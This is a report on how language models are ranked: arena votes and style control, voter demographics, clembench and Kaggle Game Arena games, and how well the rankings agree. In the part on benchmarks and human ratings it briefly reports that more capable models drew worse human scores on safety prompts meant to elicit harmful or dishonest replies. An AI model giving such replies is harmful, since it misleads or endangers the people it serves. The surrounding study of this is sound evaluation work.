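The chat arena's votes record which reply people chose, but not why. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) looked for the reasons in Compar:IA, an arena that works much like Arena and that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. They took 137,293 French-language votes that had a winner and reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting, since some conversations continued afterwards.

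A program then counted the bold passages, headings, list items, code blocks and emoji in each reply, and measured its length, readability and variety of vocabulary. Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog", with four different words out of five, scores 80%. Long texts repeat more words, so the researchers averaged this score over a moving window of 50 words, which makes it nearly independent of length. They then added the differences in these features between the two replies to a Bradley–Terry model and estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning.

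Two features stood out. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after allowing for the other features and for which models had written the two replies. For varied vocabulary the figure was 16.8%. Between evenly matched models, such differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%. That sounds slight, but on the rating scale it is worth about 18 and 27 points, and only 7 points separate the top two on Arena. (French voters on another site needn't behave exactly as Arena's do.)

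The estimate for bold text depended heavily on which other features the calculation included. With bold alone, it was 27%. It fell to 19% when the researchers added the other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and language, which required leaving out some votes. With the same additions, the estimate for lists fell from 16.8% to 6.6% and then to 1.7%, which is no longer distinguishable from zero.

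The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. If every reply with a list also had bold text, and no other reply had either, the votes could reveal the combined effect of the two features but not the separate effect of each. Real replies overlap less completely, so the votes provide some information about each feature, but it comes from the minority of contests in which one reply has more lists and the other has more bold text. The effect of varied vocabulary is easier to isolate because varied vocabulary has little to do with length, but the measure is still ambiguous because a reply full of exact technical terms also scores highly.

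Even a well-isolated association doesn't show that bold text causes people to vote for a reply. Better models may use more of it. Zilinskas and colleagues' figure for bold text was 29.1% when they ignored which model had written each reply and 11% when they accounted for it, so much of the raw association reflects differences between models. Within a single model's output, bold text may still be more common in replies that people prefer for other reasons.

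The figure for bold text was 15.8% when the user had written only one message before voting and 3.1% when the user had written several, while the figure for vocabulary hardly changed. People may be less impressed by formatting once they have read more. But users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or be more careful readers from the start. Only 11% of the votes came from the longer conversations.

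### Style control

Arena's answer to the problem is a correction called style control, which LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced for length, headings, bold text and lists. It is a regression that extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + …))

Each *d* is the difference between the two replies in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and each *g* is the weight that best fits the votes. The program estimates the weights and the models' scores together, then ranks the models by their scores alone. In effect, it predicts which model would win if both replies had the same length and formatting.

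The correction can change rankings drastically. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, it moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium, a French model, from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence, because people expect GPT-5.3 to lead because of other evaluations.

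They looked for stronger evidence by comparing the rankings from their own data with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. If style control removes a bias but not the effect of ability, the corrected ranking should agree better with the benchmarks. It agreed slightly less well with all seven. With Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities, for example, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after the correction for formatting. None of these differences was statistically clear, and some comparisons covered as few as ten models. The correction may therefore do no harm, but they found no evidence that it brings the ranking closer to ability.

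A likely reason is that style can be part of quality. An explanation of "ugly" for a child should be short, perhaps with the new word in bold, and a recipe for a cook should have numbered steps. A model that is good at this writes replies with a distinctive style, and people prefer them. The regression can't distinguish this from a model using bold text to impress, so it removes whatever goes with the measured features, whether or not the style improved the reply. It also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone.

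Separating the two would take an experiment in which people judge the same content with different formatting. Until someone runs a large one, Zilinskas and colleagues' recommendation to publish both rankings and treat the difference between them as a measure of how much depends on presentation is sensible.

### Whose preferences

Anyone can vote on Arena, but that does not make its voters representative. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying the latest models. They also warned that questions typed into a chat window may not resemble specialised or commercial use. In their data, which ran to January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena later described its community as diverse, which may well be accurate, but its FAQ gives no figures for age, sex or occupation.

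HUMAINE, a project that the research company Prolific published in 2025, recruited its voters rather than relying on whoever chose to take part. In the project, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, divided into 22 demographic groups, compared 28 models in conversation. Their preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic the project recorded, and some models' ranks shifted considerably between younger and older people. People who run an arena without recording voters' ages can't detect or correct for such a difference.

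A single ranking can hide differences between groups of voters. Suppose 60 younger voters prefer A to B by 42 to 18, and 40 older voters prefer B by 32 to 8. Each model gets 50 votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores and predicts that each is equally likely to win a vote, which is wrong for both groups. A company with mainly older customers should choose B.

Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's overall ranking has this fault on a large scale, and that voters divide mainly by language. They analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Within single language families, the top five models' ranks differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. One of the five, xAI's Grok-4, came last among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

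Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. But 72% would also cancel if all voters belonged to one group and split 64 to 36 between two models, since each of the 36 votes offsets one of the 64. A rating gap of only 100 points produces such a split, and Arena deliberately pairs models of similar strength.

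They also show that the overall ranking fits only 21% of the votes to a given standard, while five separate rankings together fit over 96% to the same standard. A vote passes if any one of the five fits it, so even two rankings in exactly opposite orders would do very well, because every vote agrees with one or the other. The result shows that one ranking fits badly, but doesn't by itself establish that there are five kinds of voter.

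The differences between languages are better evidence, though small groups exaggerate them. The researchers ranked models for any group with at least 50 votes, which is fewer than the number of models. A model that wins all of its few votes gets a score with no upper limit, so the scores in a small group spread widely by chance. To guard against this, the researchers also ranked the models on random groups of votes. Those scores spread much less than the language scores, which suggests that the languages do differ, as long as the random groups were of similar size.

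Zilinskas and colleagues compared the model ranking from Compar:IA's French votes with Arena's leaderboards. The rank correlation was 0.779 with Arena's French leaderboard, across 40 models, and 0.792 with its overall leaderboard, across 49. If language largely determined preferences, the French leaderboard should have been the closer match. French may be a poor test, though, since French and English speakers could want much the same from a chatbot while Arabic speakers want something else. Arena publishes separate rankings by language and by type of question, which are a better starting point for readers with a particular group of users in mind, although each rests on fewer votes than the overall ranking.

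## The case for interactive play

Arena can rank agents on jobs that take many steps, but it still needs people to react to most of the work. In clembench, a program does all the scoring. A game has rules and a definite end, so the program only has to check whether each move is legal and whether the players reached the goal.

### How clembench runs a game

To add a game to clembench, a designer writes prompt templates, parsing rules and a game flow, as Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues explain in *clembench2024* (2024). The templates give each player the rules and goal in ordinary language, with gaps for details such as the word to guess. The parsing rules define the format of a valid reply. In Taboo, for example, a clue must begin with "CLUE:" and a guess with "GUESS:". The game flow determines whose turn comes next and when play stops. The designer also decides how to score the quality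 of finished games from 0 to 100.

A game instance is a template with its gaps filled in, such as Taboo with the target "ugly" and its three banned words. One play-through of an instance is an episode. The 2025 version that Schlangen and colleagues describe has 14 text games with 817 instances, and five games with pictures.

The game master compares every reply with the parsing rules and keeps a record of the episode. It may prompt the player again after an invalid reply, and it aborts the episode if the player still doesn't make a valid move. Chalamalasetti and colleagues chose to reject even slight variations in format because accepting them would have required a program that interprets what a player meant.

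Their first version had five basic games:

| Game | What the players do | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | One describes a word without using banned words, the other guesses it | 100 divided by the number of guesses |
| Wordle | One guesses a five-letter word, with feedback on each letter | Higher for fewer guesses, with a limit of six |
| Drawing | One dictates a picture on a grid, the other copies it | F1 score of the copy |
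| Reference | One describes one of three pictures, the other picks it out | 100 or 0 |
| Private/shared | One answers a travel agent's questions and keeps track of what the agent has learned | Combines correct answers with correct tracking |

The F1 score in the drawing game penalises both missing and extra cells. If the original has ten filled cells and the copier fills eight, six of them correctly, 75% of the copier's cells are right and 60% of the original's cells are present. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which gives a score of 67.

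### The "ugly" episode, turn by turn

The transcript that Schlangen and colleagues print contains two separate conversations, although Llama-3.1-405B plays both parts. The game master opens the first by telling the describer that this is a collaborative word-guessing game. It also gives the target, the three banned words, and an instruction to be brief and begin with "CLUE:". The model replies with the label and a clue about something that doesn't please the eye.

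The game master accepts the clue and opens the second conversation. It tells the guesser that each clue allows one guess, that another hint will follow, and that the reply must be a single word after the label "GUESS:", and then it gives the clue. The guesser has no access to the first conversation, which contains the target and the banned words.

It replies "Eyesore", which is in the correct format and is a sensible answer to the clue. The describer's wording probably led to the mistake, because the clue began with "Something that", which suggests a noun, while the target is an adjective.

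The game master then returns to the first conversation to ask for another clue, and the printed excerpt ends there. If the describer now leaves out the label, the game master can abort the episode, which then gets no quality score.

### Why the game needs no answer key

In the game, the model has to deal with the consequences of its own first clue. A quiz item could include a clue and a wrong guess such as "eyesore", but the model would then be repairing a misunderstanding of someone else's clue. This difference is the best argument for interactive evaluation, because people who work with a chatbot over several turns also depend on how it handles what it has already said.

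Wordle shows what a single question can miss. In 2023 GPT-4 finished every episode of the basic game, which means it kept producing valid five-letter words, but its average quality score was 3.7 out of 100. When the game master also supplied a verbal clue to the target, the score rose to 49.7. The model evidently knew enough words, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues concluded that it was failing to use the feedback on its earlier guesses.

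Any permitted clue that leads the partner to guess "ugly" is a good clue, however it is worded, so the game avoids the problem that made word-overlap scores fail in open conversation.

New instances need no reference answers either, though some take manual work. A program can draw Wordle targets from a list and generate pictures for the drawing game. For Taboo, someone has to use a thesaurus to find related words to ban, then check the result. The game logic doesn't depend on the language, so Hakimov and colleagues were able to extend clembench to 30 languages by translating the prompts, parsing rules and word lists.

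Fresh instances would be of little use if each new set produced a different ranking. Beyer and colleagues replaced all the instances and compared the new ranking of 19 models with the old one. Kendall's tau was 0.71, which means about 85% of the pairs of models stayed in the same order. The researchers had also corrected some parsing and scoring rules, so the new instances can't account for all of the changes.

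### The clemscore, and whether it rewards obedience

The clemscore combines the results of all the games in one number. For each game, a program calculates the percentage of episodes that the players finished and the mean quality of those episodes. It then averages each figure over the games and multiplies:

clemscore = (average % finished × average quality) / 100

A model that finishes 90% of its episodes at an average quality of 80 gets a clemscore of 90 × 80 / 100 = 72. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 finished 96.1% of its episodes at an average quality of 61.9, for a clemscore of 59.5.

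Without the multiplication, a model could score highly while finishing very few episodes. Vicuna, a small open model, finished only 3 of 59 Taboo episodes, but its partner guessed the word on the first try in all three, so its quality score was 100.

The formula can give odd results because it multiplies two averages instead of averaging each game's product. Suppose a benchmark has two games, and a model finishes every episode of the first at quality 20 and a tenth of the episodes of the second at quality 100. Averaged across the two games, its completion rate is 55% and its quality is 60, so its clemscore is 33. If unfinished episodes counted as zero, the model would score 20 on the first game and 10 on the second, for an average of 15.

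A more common complaint is that the score measures how well a model follows a format. Early results partly support this. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the share of finished Taboo episodes rose from 29% to 69%, while quality went from 76 to 72, so nearly all the progress was in following instructions. Failure to follow the format also lowers the scores of some weak models today. The 2026 paper *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* reports a clemscore of 11.91 for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model that finished 28.57% of episodes with a quality of 41.70. If it had finished every episode at that quality, it would have scored 41.70.

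Defenders reply that clembench reports the share of episodes finished separately from the quality of play, so readers can tell what happened in these cases. In the drawing game, GPT-3.5 finished 97.5% of its episodes with a quality score of 60, while GPT-4 finished 77.5% with a score of 89. GPT-4 tended to put several turns' worth of instructions in one message, which broke the format, but it was much better at getting the picture copied. Beyer and colleagues add that format matters in its own right when a model is part of a larger program that requires replies in a set form.

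The share of finished episodes measures more than whether models follow the required format. Under the 2023 rules for Taboo, an episode counted as aborted if either player broke any rule, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues suspected that the ban on certain words explained some of GPT-4's failures. Avoiding those words is a large part of the skill that Taboo is meant to test. The quality score has a different weakness, since it covers only the episodes that a pair finished, and these may be the easier ones.

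### When a model is its own partner

Self-play creates a further difficulty, because a good clue earns nothing if the guesser can't use it. Chalamalasetti and colleagues tried all four pairings of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same Taboo instances. The last column below multiplies the two before it, which amounts to counting unfinished episodes as zero:

| Describer | Guesser | Finished | Quality | Unfinished counted as 0 |
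|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94.9% | 76.2 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 93.6 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 69.5% | 62.6 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 72.0 | 50 |

When the two models swapped roles, quality changed by 31 points. Given the variation in scores and about 40 finished episodes per mixed pairing, the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was the better describer, which a self-play score for either model would not have shown.

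In the table, GPT-4's clues surprisingly earned higher quality scores with the weaker guesser, GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4 itself. One likely reason is that more of the harder episodes went unfinished with GPT-3.5, and the quality score excludes unfinished episodes. With GPT-3.5 guessing, the pair finished 11 of the 20 episodes with the rarest words, compared with 19 of 20 in self-play. When unfinished episodes count as zero, GPT-4 scores higher with itself, as expected.

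A shared quirk could instead inflate the score. If a model associates two words that few people would connect, the association may help both copies, and the pair will look better at communicating than it is. Giving the clues to people is a way to check for this. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) did so in Italian with clues by two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, Gemma avoided them and their variants in 91% of its clues. But people could guess the word from only 23% of the clues that the models wrote under this instruction, compared with 85% of the clues that other people had written with care.

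These results show that a model can obey the rules and still give poor clues. They aren't evidence that the models shared a private code. Gemma had the target among its ten most likely answers only 11% of the time when it read its own clues, so it was worse than people at guessing from them. The models could give only one clue, of at most 30 words, and couldn't respond to a wrong guess. Larger models may behave differently.

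Testers can reduce both problems by varying the partners and scoring each role separately. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) treats describing and guessing as different tasks, which yields 15 tasks from nine clembench games.

### From partners to opponents

In competitive games the models try to beat each other, so a model's score depends on its opponents. Some games combine competition with cooperation. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (2025) adds a version of Codenames to clembench, in which one player gives a one-word clue to several words on a board and a teammate tries to find them. The teammate has to avoid the other team's words, and choosing an "assassin" word loses the game at once.

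*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition has an advantage over both quizzes and cooperative games. A fixed test has a maximum score, but a contest can separate two models as long as one is better than the other. Chatbot Arena has this advantage too, but it needs people to judge the replies, which becomes harder as models overtake experts, whereas the rules of a game determine the winner.

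However, a game's result, like Arena's ratings, doesn't measure absolute ability. Luck also matters more, since one player may have moved first or held better cards.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena is an attempt to run such contests on a scale where luck largely averages out. It is a joint project of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, its cloud division and its data-science site Kaggle. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models available in February 2026, though newer generations have since replaced several of them. At each turn, a model receives a text description of the game so far and must return one action without using a chess engine or other tools.

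Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents chess as a test of reasoning, Werewolf as a test of social deduction, and poker as a test of managing risk.

#### Chess

Each pair of models plays 40 games. White has a small advantage from moving first, so each model plays White in 20 of them. With 11 models, each plays 400 games. The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry formula, where draws count as half-wins and the weakest model's rating is fixed at zero.

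The prompt gives the position and all previous moves, but doesn't list the legal ones. If the model makes an illegal move, it is told only that the move was illegal, and it gets three more tries before it loses the game. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. The format objection applies here in a milder form, although some illegal moves, such as leaving the king in check, also show weakness at chess.

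To find out where games were won, the researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's chances after every move. The models were roughly level in the opening, where they may be repeating memorised lines, but their chances diverged in the middle game. Illegal moves also became more frequent later in the game. A quiz about standard openings would therefore have missed most of the difference between these models, because it appeared in positions that their own play had produced.

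All the models tended to play the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament that started from 20 popular openings. The rankings barely changed, except that the two Gemini models at the top swapped places.

#### Poker

The poker games are two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and both use five shared ones. Every hand starts with equal stacks of chips, so an early win gives no advantage later. A model's score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) it wins per 100 hands.

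The models play each sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping cards and seats the second time, to reduce the effect of luck in the deal. Suppose the better cards in a deal are worth 10 big blinds, and model A plays well enough to gain one more big blind per hand. A wins 11 with the better cards and loses 9 with the worse ones, so the luck cancels out and A finishes two big blinds ahead. In practice the luck cancels only partly, because the models make different decisions the second time and the hands play out differently.

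Ten models played poker in all 45 possible pairs, with 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total. Within a sequence, the models could see all the earlier hands, including their opponent's private cards, which let them adapt to the opponent's habits sooner than in ordinary poker.

#### Werewolf

Werewolf is a game of persuasion for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim every night. The other six side with the village, and they include a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who protects one player each night. During the day, the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it exiles both werewolves, and the werewolves win if they equal the other survivors in number.

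Under the usual rules, the village won 73% of 500 trial games in which Gemini 3 Pro played every part. The seer could announce itself and have the doctor protect it every night. The researchers changed the rules, for instance by forbidding the doctor to protect the same player twice in a row, and the village's win rate fell to 57%. Tuning the rules on one of the contestants is not ideal, because a different model might have found different weaknesses in them.

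Even after these changes, a model that often played a villager would win more easily than one that often played a werewolf. The researchers therefore calculated each model's win rate in each role over 31,472 games and compared models only within the same role. Their method gives more weight to roles that separate models clearly and less to those with noisy results. A model's rating is roughly its average advantage in win rate over the models it is compared with.

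Over so many games, the luck of role assignment mostly averaged out, and an ordinary Elo rating put the eight models in the same order. The breakdown by role is more useful for diagnosing weaknesses. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse as the seer, who has to share private information without attracting suspicion.

The Werewolf data also help address the partner problem, because models played with many different teammates. The researchers estimated how a team's chance of winning changes when one model replaces another. Switching to Gemini 3 Pro raised that estimated chance in every role, whichever model it replaced.

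#### Results

The ranks of seven of the models, with their scores in brackets, were:

| Model | Chess (of 11) | Poker (of 10) | Werewolf (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st (1,325) | 8th (−15.2) | 1st (+0.10%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2nd (1,297) | 6th (+5.5) | 2nd (−0.36%) |
| o3 | 3rd (1,009) | 2nd (+29.7) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th (933) | 1st (+46.6) | 3rd (−1.12%) |
| Grok 4 | 5th (773) | 3rd (+27.1) | 7th (−5.28%) |
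| GPT-5 mini | 7th (525) | 10th (−94.9) | 8th (−6.78%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th (236) | 4th (+17.6) | 4th (−1.31%) |

Google and its partners designed the tests for the three games, and Google's models came first in two of them. The researchers publish the code and game records, so outsiders can check the results. The lead in chess is also unlikely to be luck, because the margins of error for the two Gemini models don't overlap with any other model's.

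In poker, GPT-5.2 was the only model to beat every opponent. Second and third place are less informative because one model's winnings are another's losses, and GPT-5 mini alone accounted for about two thirds of all the money lost. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It might have finished lower in a field without such a weak player.

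### People as players

TextArena offers a wider choice of games, including solo puzzles, two-player contests and games for larger groups. It opened with 57 games and had 74 by the time Guertler and colleagues published their account. Models play each other or human visitors online. The site rates players with TrueSkill, a system from computer gaming that estimates each player's strength and records how uncertain that estimate is. All human visitors share a single rating under the name "Humanity", so a beginner and an expert count as the same player.

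The site also profiles each model's skills. Designers tag every game with up to five skills, such as bluffing or spatial thinking, and a model's score for a skill is a weighted average of its ratings in the games with that tag. The profile therefore depends on the designers' judgement of what each game requires. Guertler and colleagues also point out that the results mix playing strength with understanding of the rules and format. For example, some reasoning models gave away their own cards or roles. Unlike clembench, TextArena has no separate score for such failures. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live competition between AI agents, is built on TextArena's software.

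*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Kaggle's project, relies entirely on human players. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes GameArena's three games. In Akinator, the model asks questions to identify an object that a person has in mind. In Bluffing, a person makes a statement that may be made up and tries to convince the model that it is true. In Taboo, which differs from clembench's version, the person asks questions designed to make the model say a secret word, and the model tries to work out the word before it accidentally says it.

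These games produce a record of the model's reasoning as well as a result. If a person has said the object isn't alive and the model then asks whether it is a mammal, the mistake is visible at that turn, even if the model finds the answer later. Using a human player instead of a second copy of the model also removes the risk that both players share a quirk, but the tester has less control because people play differently.

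### Does skill at games carry over to work?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that the abilities needed for games like poker apply directly to real decisions under uncertainty, such as financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response. Their own results are a reason for caution, because the best model at chess and Werewolf came eighth of ten at poker, where it folded too readily. If skill doesn't carry over reliably between games, it may not carry over to supply chains either. The researchers conclude that strategic play consists of several abilities and that the platform needs more games.

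Chalamalasetti and colleagues at Potsdam make the narrower claim that a dialogue game is a valid test if someone can explain which part of language understanding it challenges. The private/shared game, for example, requires a player to keep track of what its partner already knows, as does a conversation with a customer. Such an explanation is a reason to choose one game over another, but it isn't evidence that a model that wins the game will serve customers better.

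The LM Playschool Challenge, a competition to train small models on clembench games, is a first step towards such evidence. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) reports that the final evaluation includes 360 episodes from families of games that the entrants have not seen. The competition also scores the models on fixed tests, to detect any that have become better at games but worse at other tasks. A model that did well on both would have learned something more general than how to play the games it trained on. These scores would not show whether it was also more useful at work, which testers can measure more directly by building the game from real work tasks, as SWE-bench Verified does with faults in real software.

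## Do the three approaches rank models alike?

If quizzes, votes and games all put models in the same order, a customer could choose a model using whichever test was most convenient. To check whether they do, researchers measure how similarly two leaderboards rank the models they have in common.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau does this one pair of models at a time. Suppose a quiz ranks four models A, B, C, D, and an arena ranks them B, A, D, C. Four models make six pairs. The two rankings disagree about A and B and about C and D, and they agree about the other four pairs. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

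tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and opposite rankings have a tau of −1. A tau of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as two random rankings would on average. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, or 67% in the example.

Some researchers instead use Spearman's correlation, which depends on how many places each model moves between the two rankings. In the example, every model moves one place, which gives a correlation of 0.60. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than tau, so a Spearman correlation of 0.6 in one paper and a tau of 0.4 in another may describe about the same level of agreement. Both measures ignore how close the models' scores are, so a swap between neighbours with nearly equal scores counts as much as any other swap of neighbours.

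### Clembench, Chatbot Arena and HELM in 2024

In May 2024 Beyer and colleagues compared clembench's ranking with those of Chatbot Arena, which uses preference votes, and HELM, a suite of reference-based tests. Clembench and Chatbot Arena shared 30 models and ranked about 82% of the pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.65). Clembench and HELM shared 18 models and ranked about 70% of the pairs in the same order (tau = 0.39). The leading models were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer generations have long since replaced.

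Beyer and colleagues suggest that clembench comes closer to results obtained through interaction, even though it runs offline and needs no people. This would be valuable because a program could then approximate a crowd's ranking of models.

The two figures are less far apart than they look. If two rankings of *n* models had nothing to do with each other, tau would still vary by chance around zero, with a standard error of

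√(2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1)))

This is about 0.13 for 30 models and 0.17 for 18. The agreement with Chatbot Arena is five standard errors above zero and the agreement with HELM a little over two, so both are probably real. But the gap between them is 0.26, and its own standard error is about 0.22 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a fifth of the time. (The formula strictly applies only to unrelated rankings, so this is a rough guide.)

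The two figures also come from different sets of models. On clembench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 58.30 and Llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.81, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Two other versions of GPT-4 scored 52.50 and 51.99 and could easily swap places on another test. A set with many pairs of models whose scores are far apart therefore gets a high tau, regardless of how much the tests have in common. A fair comparison would use only the models on all three lists.

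Even if the gap is real, interaction may not explain it, because most Chatbot Arena votes were based on a single exchange. Models may instead have done well on both clembench and Chatbot Arena by following instructions. A badly formatted move ends a clembench game, and a reply that ignores the request is likely to lose a vote.

The agreement with the votes is still impressive, since a tau of 0.65 is not far below the 0.71 between clembench and its own earlier run. Self-play games and human votes ranked the models of 2024 similarly, but there is only weak evidence that games agreed with the votes more closely than benchmarks did.

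### Benchmarks and human ratings

Benchmarks can also track human judgement closely. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with the preferences of 2,104 paid annotators. The study used four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Annotators read a conversation with one of these models beside one with GPT-3.5 and rated their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. The researchers then calculated 55 human scores for different kinds of request.

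Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human scores. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was among the closest, as were the school science questions of ARC and parts of MMLU on subjects such as nutrition and sociology. But human scores for open question answering and for language assistance, such as making a message about parking friendlier, were unrelated to most benchmarks. Models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse human scores on safety and on prompts designed to draw out harmful or dishonest replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily in these areas, or that the safety benchmarks are poor.

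They also tried to predict people's ratings from benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models, used it to predict the ratings of the fourth, and repeated this for each model in turn. Most predictions were close.

Four models are very few for this purpose, as the researchers acknowledge. If two unrelated measures are normally distributed, their correlation across four models will be above 0.8 one time in ten. Chance can't explain why so many benchmarks correlated with so many human scores, but the models' sizes can, because the four models differ mainly in size and larger models tend to be better at most things. Similarly, height would predict reading ability very well among four children aged 5, 8, 11 and 14, but it wouldn't identify the best reader in a class of children the same age. Schaeffer and colleagues also find only three underlying dimensions in their table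 of correlations, which is the most that data on four models can yield, and interpret the first as general ability.

The rankings appear to agree less closely for models of similar strength from different companies, which are the ones a customer usually has to choose between. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compares automatic benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models. Models that ranked high on Arena generally did well on the benchmarks too. But all the benchmarks designed to measure alignment with what people want agreed with Arena less closely than their developers had reported at release, and the agreement had fallen most for AlpacaEval and MixEval. A benchmark that matched the votes on one generation of models may therefore not match them on the next.

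### Chess, poker and Werewolf against the votes

Kaggle Game Arena and Arena have tested many of the same models, so their rankings can be compared directly. The comparison in this part is this report's own calculation. It uses the results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published for models available in February 2026 and the ranks on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. It covers ten of the eleven chess models, leaving out Claude Haiku 4.5:

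| Model | Order in chess | Order in votes | Rank on Arena's full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| o3 | 3 | 6 | 119 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5 | 108 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 9 | 160 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 7 | 120 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 187 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 8 | 131 |

The chess and vote rankings agree on 31 of the 45 pairs of models (Kendall's tau = 0.38). With ten models the standard error is 0.25, so this result alone would be weak evidence that the two rankings are related.

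Ten of the 14 disagreements involve one of the two Claude models, which voters liked but which played chess badly. Without them tau would be 0.71, though dropping models after seeing the results always inflates the agreement. Of the other four disagreements, one is between o3 and GPT-5.2 and another is between the two Grok models. In both cases the chess ratings have overlapping margins of error, so the order in chess could be due to luck.

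The date of the votes probably matters little. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, ranks the two Gemini and two Claude models in the same order as in November. The choice of model version matters slightly more, since tau falls to 0.33 with Arena's separate entries for the Claude models with extended reasoning switched on.

Eight of the ten models also played both poker and Werewolf. Comparing each game with the votes on the same eight models avoids the problem with the clembench figures:

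| Game | Pairs in the same order as the votes | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 26 of 28 | 0.86 |
| Chess | 19 of 28 | 0.36 |
| Poker | 14 of 28 | 0.00 |

The standard error for eight models is 0.29, so the result for Werewolf is very unlikely to be chance, while the result for chess could be. All three games run over many turns and have rules that decide the winner, so those features can't explain why Werewolf's ranking is close to the votes. Werewolf is the only one whose players talk to each other. Perhaps a model that writes persuasively does well with both other players and voters. That would also fit clembench's fairly high agreement with Chatbot Arena, since many of clembench's games depend on clear wording. Eight models are too few to confirm this explanation.

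Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, which can be compared with the vote and chess rankings. Nine of the models in the chess table have an index score. Among those nine, tau is 0.58 between votes and the index, 0.53 between chess and the index, and 0.39 between chess and votes. The standard error is 0.27, so these differences are too small to show that any two of the approaches rank models more like each other than like the third.

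### When rankings agree

Close agreement may mean that one of two tests is redundant. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf, and an LLM judge scored their social skills. The models' average judge scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with their game ratings. *SOCIALGYM* therefore rates models by game results without the judge, which costs money and may be biased. The finding may not extend to ordinary conversations, because a judge that reads the record of a game can often tell who is winning, and most conversations have no winner.

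Two rankings can also agree because they have the same bias. An LLM judge can compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, which takes fewer comparisons than judging all possible pairs. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that rankings made with an anchor had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with Arena's human ranking. This means that the anchor rankings put about 95% of pairs in the same order as the all-pairs ranking, but only about 74% in the same order as the human ranking. The 0.90 shows that the shortcut reproduces the judge's preferences, including any that people don't share.

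### When rankings disagree

Advocates of games often take low agreement as a sign that games measure something new. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) introduces challenges based on the television series *Squid Game*. Models' total pass rates correlated at only 0.37 with their Chatbot Arena scores, and results on individual challenges correlated weakly with two reference-based benchmarks, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. The paper interprets this to mean that "dynamic" and "static" abilities may be largely separate.

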